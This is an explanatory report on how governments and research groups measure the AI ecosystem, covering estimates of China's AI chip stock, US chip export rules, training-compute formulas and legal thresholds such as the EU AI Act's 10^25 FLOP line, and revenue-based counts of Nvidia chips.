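# Technical monitoring of the AI ecosystem to inform governments

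## What governments try to observe about AI, and who measures it

Technical monitoring of the AI ecosystem is the repeated measurement of how companies and countries build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It covers how many specialised chips they own, how much computing goes into a model, what the models can do, who uses them and what goes wrong. Research groups, international organisations and government agencies do some of this work because governments now make decisions about chip exports, electricity supply and the safety of AI models, while private companies hold most of the relevant information. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should build this capacity themselves. They use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean repeating those measurements to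 track changes.

Chip exports illustrate the difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to license sales of advanced chips abroad. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. An official reviewing such an application has to judge how much difference another hundred thousand chips would make, which depends on how many China already has. BIS wrote that its conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but its explanation of the rule contains no estimate of China's capabilities.

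Nobody publishes an authoritative figure for China's total AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part attempt to estimate it, describes the question as unanswered and expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate. Members of Congress want an official one. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Husted and Warner, would require cabinet secretaries to report each year on China's total AI computing capacity, including the chips held by its five most capable organisations and the locations of its data centres. House members introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) in November 2025. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Roll Call (2026).

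### Chips, models and estimates

AI systems run on specialised processors, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" means both this hardware and the work it does. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers pass enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, repeatedly comparing its output with the data and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The trained values are the model's weights, and the total FLOP used to produce them is its training compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

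Training comes in bursts of weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as people use the product. The same chips can often do either job, so counting a company's chips does not show how it uses them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took the larger share.

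A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts the files and logs the downloads. The developer can't see what people do with the model after they download it. Researchers compare models of both kinds using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some researchers combine many benchmark results into one score per model, called a capability index. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability level of its time.

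Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak operations per second, at a low numerical precision, by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits, is worth about 0.15 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk therefore counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers probably bought as about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

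ChinaTalk adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its 90% interval, the range in which the estimator believes the true value lies with 90% probability, is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The interval extends two million above the central value but only one million below it. This is common for quantities with hidden parts, because a hidden part can be several times larger than supposed but can't be less than zero.

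### One number, from trace to decision

Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power is a good example of how public traces lead to an estimate, then an indicator, and finally a decision.

Companies and governments make some information relevant to AI monitoring public for other reasons. Chip designers publish accounts for their shareholders, and the large cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, report what they spend on buildings and equipment. None of these documents includes the number of AI chips in China.

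Estimating who owns AI chips requires a model of who bought what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) first estimates how many chips of five kinds exist (Nvidia's, AMD's, Huawei's, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium). It then divides them among owners using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' figures and Epoch's own study of the largest data centres. Every stage involves judgement, which leaves the estimates uncertain. Google's TPUs, for example, come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

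The indicator is one estimate divided by another, a single figure that people can quote and follow over time. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had declined. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Together, these estimates imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies held about one million.

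The influence of measurement is harder to trace at the last step, the decision. Epoch AI published its indicator in April 2026, three months after BIS had changed its policy, and BIS cited no comparable figure. The administration did have figures from Nvidia, an interested party. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), Nvidia gave the government a report in 2025 forecasting that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, would sell one million AI chips that year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress that China could make just 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Huawei could also sell from a stockpile, but a fivefold gap is too large to ignore. President Trump agreed to the H200 sales in December 2025. The Wire China credits both Nvidia's pitch and its chief executive's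 personal diplomacy, and outsiders cannot tell how much the forecast mattered.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that "numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions." Qian argues that perceived threats do more than benchmark results to determine how large an American lead feels safe. The claim that numbers don't drive decisions is probably too strong as a general rule, since BIS wrote one into its January policy, which caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. But the cap depends on American sales, so an official can apply it without knowing anything about China's existing stock.

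### Three routes by which outsiders learn the facts

Customs statistics and satellite images also provide public evidence about AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch consistent with smuggling. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and other public sources to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. Nobody needs permission for this kind of work, and sceptics can repeat it. It mostly reveals size, since a photograph of a data centre's roof does not show which model the machines inside are training.

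The second route is access granted by companies. A developer may let outside testers use a model before release or show them internal records. For some questions, such as what an unreleased model can do, this may be the only way to get an answer without legal compulsion. The company usually decides which version the testers see and for how long, and it may limit what they publish. Testers who depend on being invited back also have a reason to be cautious about reporting unfavorable results.

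Governments do not have to rely on companies' goodwill for reports required by law. Under the January rule, an applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, have an independent laboratory check the chip's performance, and list remote users from China and several other countries. In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how those data centres check their customers. Shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients with US headquarters, on condition of monthly reports.

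Much of what governments collect this way never reaches the public. Export licence records are normally confidential, and outsiders saw the US records on AI chip exports to China only because the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a statutory power to release them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The records show requests for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and approvals for 879,868, Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so if most of the approved chips were of that class, delivering them all would have nearly doubled the one million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's indicator. However, a licence only permits a shipment, and Mathur found that approved orders from several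 Chinese companies were still marked "not shipped".

### Who does the measuring

Most organisations lean towards one route, but few rely on it alone. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models, works largely from public traces. It keeps databases of training compute, chips and data centres, and runs its own model evaluations. Its past and present partners include the UK government. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gathers statistics on research, investment, performance and policy, many of them from other organisations. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It catalogues national AI policies, publishes data on AI and tracks reports of incidents.

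Organizations that test AI models need access to them. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports. Both institutes get early access to models mainly through agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers instead. It supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand documentation from the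 companies that provide them.

### Five tests of a measurement

What a government can conclude from any of these bodies' figures depends on what the figure covers, what it is a proxy for, how large its error is, whether the measured party can change it, and whether it is independent of other measurements. Estimates of China's compute show why each of these matters.

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates about an eighth. Epoch AI has also published a figure of 15%, for May 2025, but it measures the performance of GPU clusters by the country where they are located. Someone who wants China to look weak or strong can therefore pick a figure that does so and quote it accurately.

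A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. The H100-equivalent is an imperfect proxy for a chip's usefulness, because memory, connections between chips and software matter as well as arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which counts as about a seventh of an H100 but is arguably better at inference because of its large memory bandwidth. Compute is in turn a proxy for what a country's models can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with compute because large computing installations are detectable and their capacity is quantifiable, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace. It also warns that compute alone does not determine capability. A laboratory can save effort by training its model on the outputs of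 a stronger one, so a gap in chips may overstate the gap in models.

Some parts of an estimate are more uncertain than others. ChinaTalk's range for China's legal purchases of foreign chips is relatively narrow, at 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, because the sellers are public companies with published accounts. Smuggled and rented chips cause most of the remaining spread. A range can also be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. In April 2026 ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of China's compute to renting abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that by November a new model had lowered the share to about a fifth. Part of that drop may be a real change in China's stock of compute, and part may be a correction to the earlier estimate.

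The companies being measured have incentives to skew the figures, some upward and some downward. Nvidia gained from a high forecast of Huawei's sales, which supported its case for selling in China. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Chinese laboratories gain from disclosing little compute, since low figures make them look efficient and understate their need for chips while they are under export control scrutiny. It therefore multiplies by 1.5 the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one training run. An upward correction is reasonable, but the factor of 1.5 is a guess.

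Independence is the hardest of the five to judge. That second article estimates the total from demand, without counting chips, and also reaches about 2.8 million. The writer estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Assuming that chips in service are busy 55% of the time raises this to about 431,000, and adding 128,000 for training brings it to roughly 558,000. The last step multiplies this by five, on the assumption that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, which counts in their favour, but the agreement confirms little beyond the order of magnitude, and the second writer concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.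 Agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI on legal chip sales would be even weaker evidence, because ChinaTalk took those sales figures from Epoch AI's data.

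## The training compute of a single model, and the legal thresholds tied to it

Legislators have mostly used training compute to single out the most advanced AI models, because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, but people often confuse it with the speed of the machines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The American reporting threshold was 10^26 operations in total, which 100,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed perform in about five weeks. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) gave it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require about 100 billion H100s, roughly 5,000 times the world's estimated stock.

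### Two ways to calculate it

Developers can work out the total from the hardware they used or from the design of the model. Companies may use either method under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In the annex, the European Commission (2025) gives the hardware formula as

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips reach on average. The design formula, for large language models, is

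C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a language model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. For each token, predicting the next one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is one of the few models near the frontier for which outsiders can use both formulas. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design activates only 37 billion for any one token, so P is 37 billion. The design formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25, eighteen times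 too much.

For the hardware formula, the report gives 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the model's hardware, describes the H800 as similar to the H100 apart from slower links between chips and slower high-precision arithmetic. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, the H800s would have performed 9.9×10^24 FLOP.

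Dividing the design figure by this maximum gives a utilisation of 33%. The like-for-like figure is about 35%, because the 14.8 trillion tokens were used only in pre-training, the long main stage in which the model learns to predict text, and that stage took 2.664 million of the hours. Chips can be in use and still run well below peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. The H800's slower links make these waits longer.

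DeepSeek's utilisation depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) measured 8-bit speeds almost twice as high as 16-bit speeds for large matrices on an H800. If the peak is doubled, DeepSeek's utilisation falls to about 17%.

The choice between the 16-bit and 8-bit peak matters to a regulator who has only the chip-hours. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's training compute comes to 5×10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 9.9×10^24 with the 8-bit peak, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The design formula gives a third of the threshold.

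The two formulas can also be used to partly check whether DeepSeek reported its chip-hours honestly. Even at full 16-bit speed, the stated tokens and parameters would have required about 920,000 chip-hours, so a claim much below that would have been hard to believe. The disclosed figure is well above it. But the check could miss under-reporting, because if DeepSeek had used 4 million hours, the implied utilisation would only drop to about 23%, which is not absurd. Every input to the check also comes from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's report states that its total excludes earlier research and experiments.

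### Models whose developers disclose nothing

For most closed models, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, whose database of more than 3,200 systems supplies most published figures, then estimates compute from public information about the developer's chips and the length of the training run, or from the performance of similar models whose compute it knows. It labels its estimates by confidence, and the least certain are marked "speculative".

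Suppose a company is known to have trained a model on 20,000 H100s, but outsiders don't know whether the run took two months or four, or whether utilisation was 30% or 50%. The hardware formula then gives anything from 3×10^25 to just over 10^26 FLOP. That range shows that the model passed a threshold of 10^25, but not whether it passed one of 10^26. With 100,000 chips, every combination of these durations and utilisation rates would pass both thresholds. A rough outside estimate can therefore show whether a model passed a legal threshold, provided the model isn't close to it.

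Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, there would have been a run of about 2.5×10^27 FLOP within a year of Grok 4's release in July 2025, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest on a page that links to data from July 2026. Single runs may have stopped growing so fast, or larger ones may have taken place that outsiders lack the information to estimate. It isn't possible to tell which from the public record, and the difference matters a great deal to governments.

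### The legal lines and where they came from

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | Applies since August 2025 |
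| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Sign that a model is "general-purpose" | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Model counts as a frontier model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Model counts as a frontier model | Signed December 2025 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 reflects the market at the end of 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that negotiators created the category of systemic risk in a political agreement on 8 December 2023. A day later, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that the threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it, and he cited a study by the nonprofit The Future Society for this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took the opposite view. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024)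 argued that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, so the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. Clark's company stood to be regulated, but his prediction has held up better than Hacker's objection.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of any known model when President Biden signed the order. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, interpret it as meant to capture future systems, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a run of that size. They estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million in rented computing, against $7 million for 10^25. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, regulators gain some 15 to 20 months by setting a threshold ten times higher. The 10^23 threshold for biological models has weaker support. Heim and Koessler found little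 research on whether more compute reliably makes these models more capable. They also note that specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, which would bring many small developers into scope.

California and New York adopted the compute threshold from Biden's executive order after the order was revoked. No model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order, but the largest models had passed it by the time the states adopted it.

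None of these thresholds is based on a measurement of the compute at which models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler write that the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain, and that the best argument for a threshold at the frontier was that some models there might already show warning signs. The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23, differs in that the European Commission published its data. It calculated the training compute of eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and got values from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed 10^22. The final threshold is near the bottom of the range, and one of the eight models falls below it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the condition that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

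Companies estimate their own totals. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. That margin is far tighter than outsiders achieve for closed models. The two approved formulas can also differ by more than 30% when applied mechanically. For DeepSeek-V3, the hardware formula with the Commission's 50% utilisation figure gives a result 1.5 times that of the design formula. A developer can do better because it knows its real utilisation. Still, a provider that honestly reports 8×10^24 may have trained a model slightly above 10^25.

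### How many models cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and that 81 would exceed 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). In April 2025, when the forecast was made, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

The forecast starts from all the computing that companies will devote to AI and assumes that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of a published projection of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, and the weights are admittedly subjective. The forecast assigns 40% of the computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. It assumes that the largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training budget. It divides the budget among size bands using a pattern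 in past data, in which models ten times larger receive in total about eight to thirteen times as much compute. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. A simulation then draws models in each band until they use up its budget, which gives the number of models.

The forecast uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so it probably undercounts models far behind the frontier. The number of models the law covers could also differ from the forecast, because some models will never be on sale in Europe and companies that modify an existing model may bring additional ones into scope.

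Later counts are patchy. At the end of 2023, Hacker knew of perhaps four models above 10^25. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name four, only one of them officially reported, and thought there might be a handful more. Nine months later there were about 30. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. That would be at least as fast as Kumar and Manning's central estimate, which requires about 37 new models a year, but it is a rough expectation rather than a count. There is no comparable later figure for 10^26.

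### From compute to risk

The argument for using training compute as a proxy for risk is that more compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss brings greater capabilities, and greater capabilities bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

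The link between compute and loss is the best supported by evidence. Researchers have measured it repeatedly, and they call the resulting curves scaling laws. But each scaling law holds only for a given design and training method, and these improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate held, a result that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 7×10^23 by the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that newer models need less compute for similar results. It performed comparably to GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests, though Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4o at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, more than ten times DeepSeek's figure. Both the performance comparison and the GPT-4o figure are uncertain, because developers choose their own tests and OpenAI has not disclosed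 its compute. Even so, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between two models that users might have found hard to tell apart.

Models usually become more capable as their loss falls, but not smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, then improved suddenly. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The distinction matters less to a regulator than it may seem, because a model that can suddenly complete a dangerous task is a concern even if earlier models failed only near the end and their error had been falling steadily.

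The step from capability to risk is the weakest, because risk depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how good the defences are and how widely people rely on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is an even more indirect one. It therefore advises against using compute to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

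### Hard cases

Many of the objections concern computing that improves a model but never enters the total. The rules differ in what they count:

| Use of computing | EU guidelines | Executive Order 14110 | Heim and Koessler's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
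| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

After pre-training, developers now improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct solutions. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue in an article that each operation used this way adds far more capability than one used for further pre-training. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they assume OpenAI built from it using less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Part of the gain probably comes from o1 thinking longer when it answers, which uses no training compute. In a second example, which involves less guesswork, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during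 reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the compute of pre-training.

Heim and Koessler had proposed counting only pre-training, because later stages usually added around 1% and at most about 14% in a large model. That looked reasonable in 2024 but no longer does. The rule that adds all stages together works better, and will work better still if reinforcement learning keeps growing, since the total will rise with it. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers reported that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. This growth has to slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, because the developer's overall budget then limits it. Their objection is therefore strongest for models with a small amount of very effective reinforcement learning.

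Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Under the EU guidelines, a provider doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, though it must count the compute behind any weights it copies into the new model. This may be tolerable when the teacher is on the European market, because the law already covers it. It is a bigger problem when the teacher never leaves the company, since its abilities can still reach the public through a student far below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this with a separate clause for models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

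The European Commission wants a model's training total to include the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt, because providers may be unable to recognise it as synthetic. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, although the Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers call that an extreme case. Leaving this computing out would rarely, by itself, change whether a model crosses a legal threshold. No rule includes the computing used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. That is a bigger gap in principle, because training them can take a lot of computing and their quality largely determines what the main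 model learns.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is what the design formula gives for the whole of DeepSeek-V3. Pinsent Masons reported from the draft guidelines that the EU AI Office assumed no existing modification was that large. The R1-Zero result suggests that a third is too high. That modification used a fifth of the original compute and greatly improved the model's mathematical ability, but an outside company that did the same would not have become a provider by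 this test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the equivalent limit at 3×10^25 FLOP.

A model can do much more with a web browser or a coding environment than without one, but these tools add nothing to its training compute.

### The reply that a threshold is only a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say they miss what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler argue that it should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that the choice of required safeguards should then depend on tests of the models themselves. They point to similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though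 that number is not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

The EU AI Act mostly works this way. A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing such a risk, based on criteria such as the number of users. A fixed number is also useful to companies. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a critical legal analysis, accepts that a test based on several qualitative criteria would create too much uncertainty, and instead recommends more care in choosing what to measure.

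The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since those models only face some paperwork and testing. It is weaker against the hard cases above, because nearly all of them involve capable models that stay under the threshold and so never get a closer look. How useful a threshold remains depends on whether the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers think frontier capabilities will probably continue to arise in those models. If so, a threshold will keep catching the first models with those abilities, but it will miss the models that reproduce them with less compute a year or two later. Anyone worried about misuse by many people, rather than about the unknown properties of the newest system, should care about those later models at least as much.

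Regulators can change the threshold, and there are arguments for both lowering and raising it. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. However, a growing number of ordinary models exceed 10^25, and a higher threshold would let a small office concentrate on the few that matter. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

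Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, which would need no such decisions. They estimate that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would be covered if the law applied to every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. To apply this threshold, regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which they can't learn from a public record that still lists a model from July 2025 as the largest.

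## The world's stock of AI chips and data centres

A developer's chips limit how large a model it can train. Outsiders can count chips more easily than training runs because companies buy and sell chips, a few factories make them, and the data centres that house them are large enough to see in satellite images.

### The unit, and what it counts

The usual unit for these counts is the H100-equivalent, which rates a chip by its peak speed relative to the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now widely use it for inference, and the major laboratories also use it for training. The choice of precision rarely changes how chips compare, because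 most chips speed up in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

A total in H100-equivalents can refer to chips sold, owned, used or located in a country, and the same chips can count towards a different party under each measure. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, owns the chips at its Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. If a Chinese laboratory rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company, the seller is American, the owner and location are Malaysian, and the user is Chinese.

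Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures credit rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so ownership figures don't show how much compute they have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

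Epoch AI also counts some chips that aren't in use. It tries to count chips once customers have received them, but installing them and switching them on may take months. It doesn't subtract retired chips either, though this matters little while the total is growing so fast.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reports revenue from "compute", which is mostly chips and servers, separately from revenue from networking equipment. Compute revenue was $111 billion between February and October 2025. Epoch AI removes a few percent for software and cloud services and spreads the rest over calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later.

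It then divides each quarter's revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors. In the quarter ending in October 2025, for example, the B300 made up two-thirds of sales of Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's. Dividing each chip's revenue by its average price gives the number sold. The table shows the result for July to September 2025, with chip numbers and prices from Epoch AI. Multiplying the two gives each chip's revenue.

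| Nvidia chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 |

Price is the least certain input to revenue-based estimates of chip sales. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, and buyers pay different amounts. For the B300, Epoch AI considered a range of $38,000 to $49,000, based partly on a report that Apple paid up to $4 million for a rack of 72 chips. The same revenue implies 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high price. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the quarter, 461,000 to 638,000, is slightly wider.

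Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a rare check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its overestimate of the older chips partly offsets its underestimate of Blackwells. But each Blackwell is worth about two and a half H100s, so the model's total is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents too low, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time. The close match on the older chips is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI had raised its price assumptions for them partly to fit Huang's figures.

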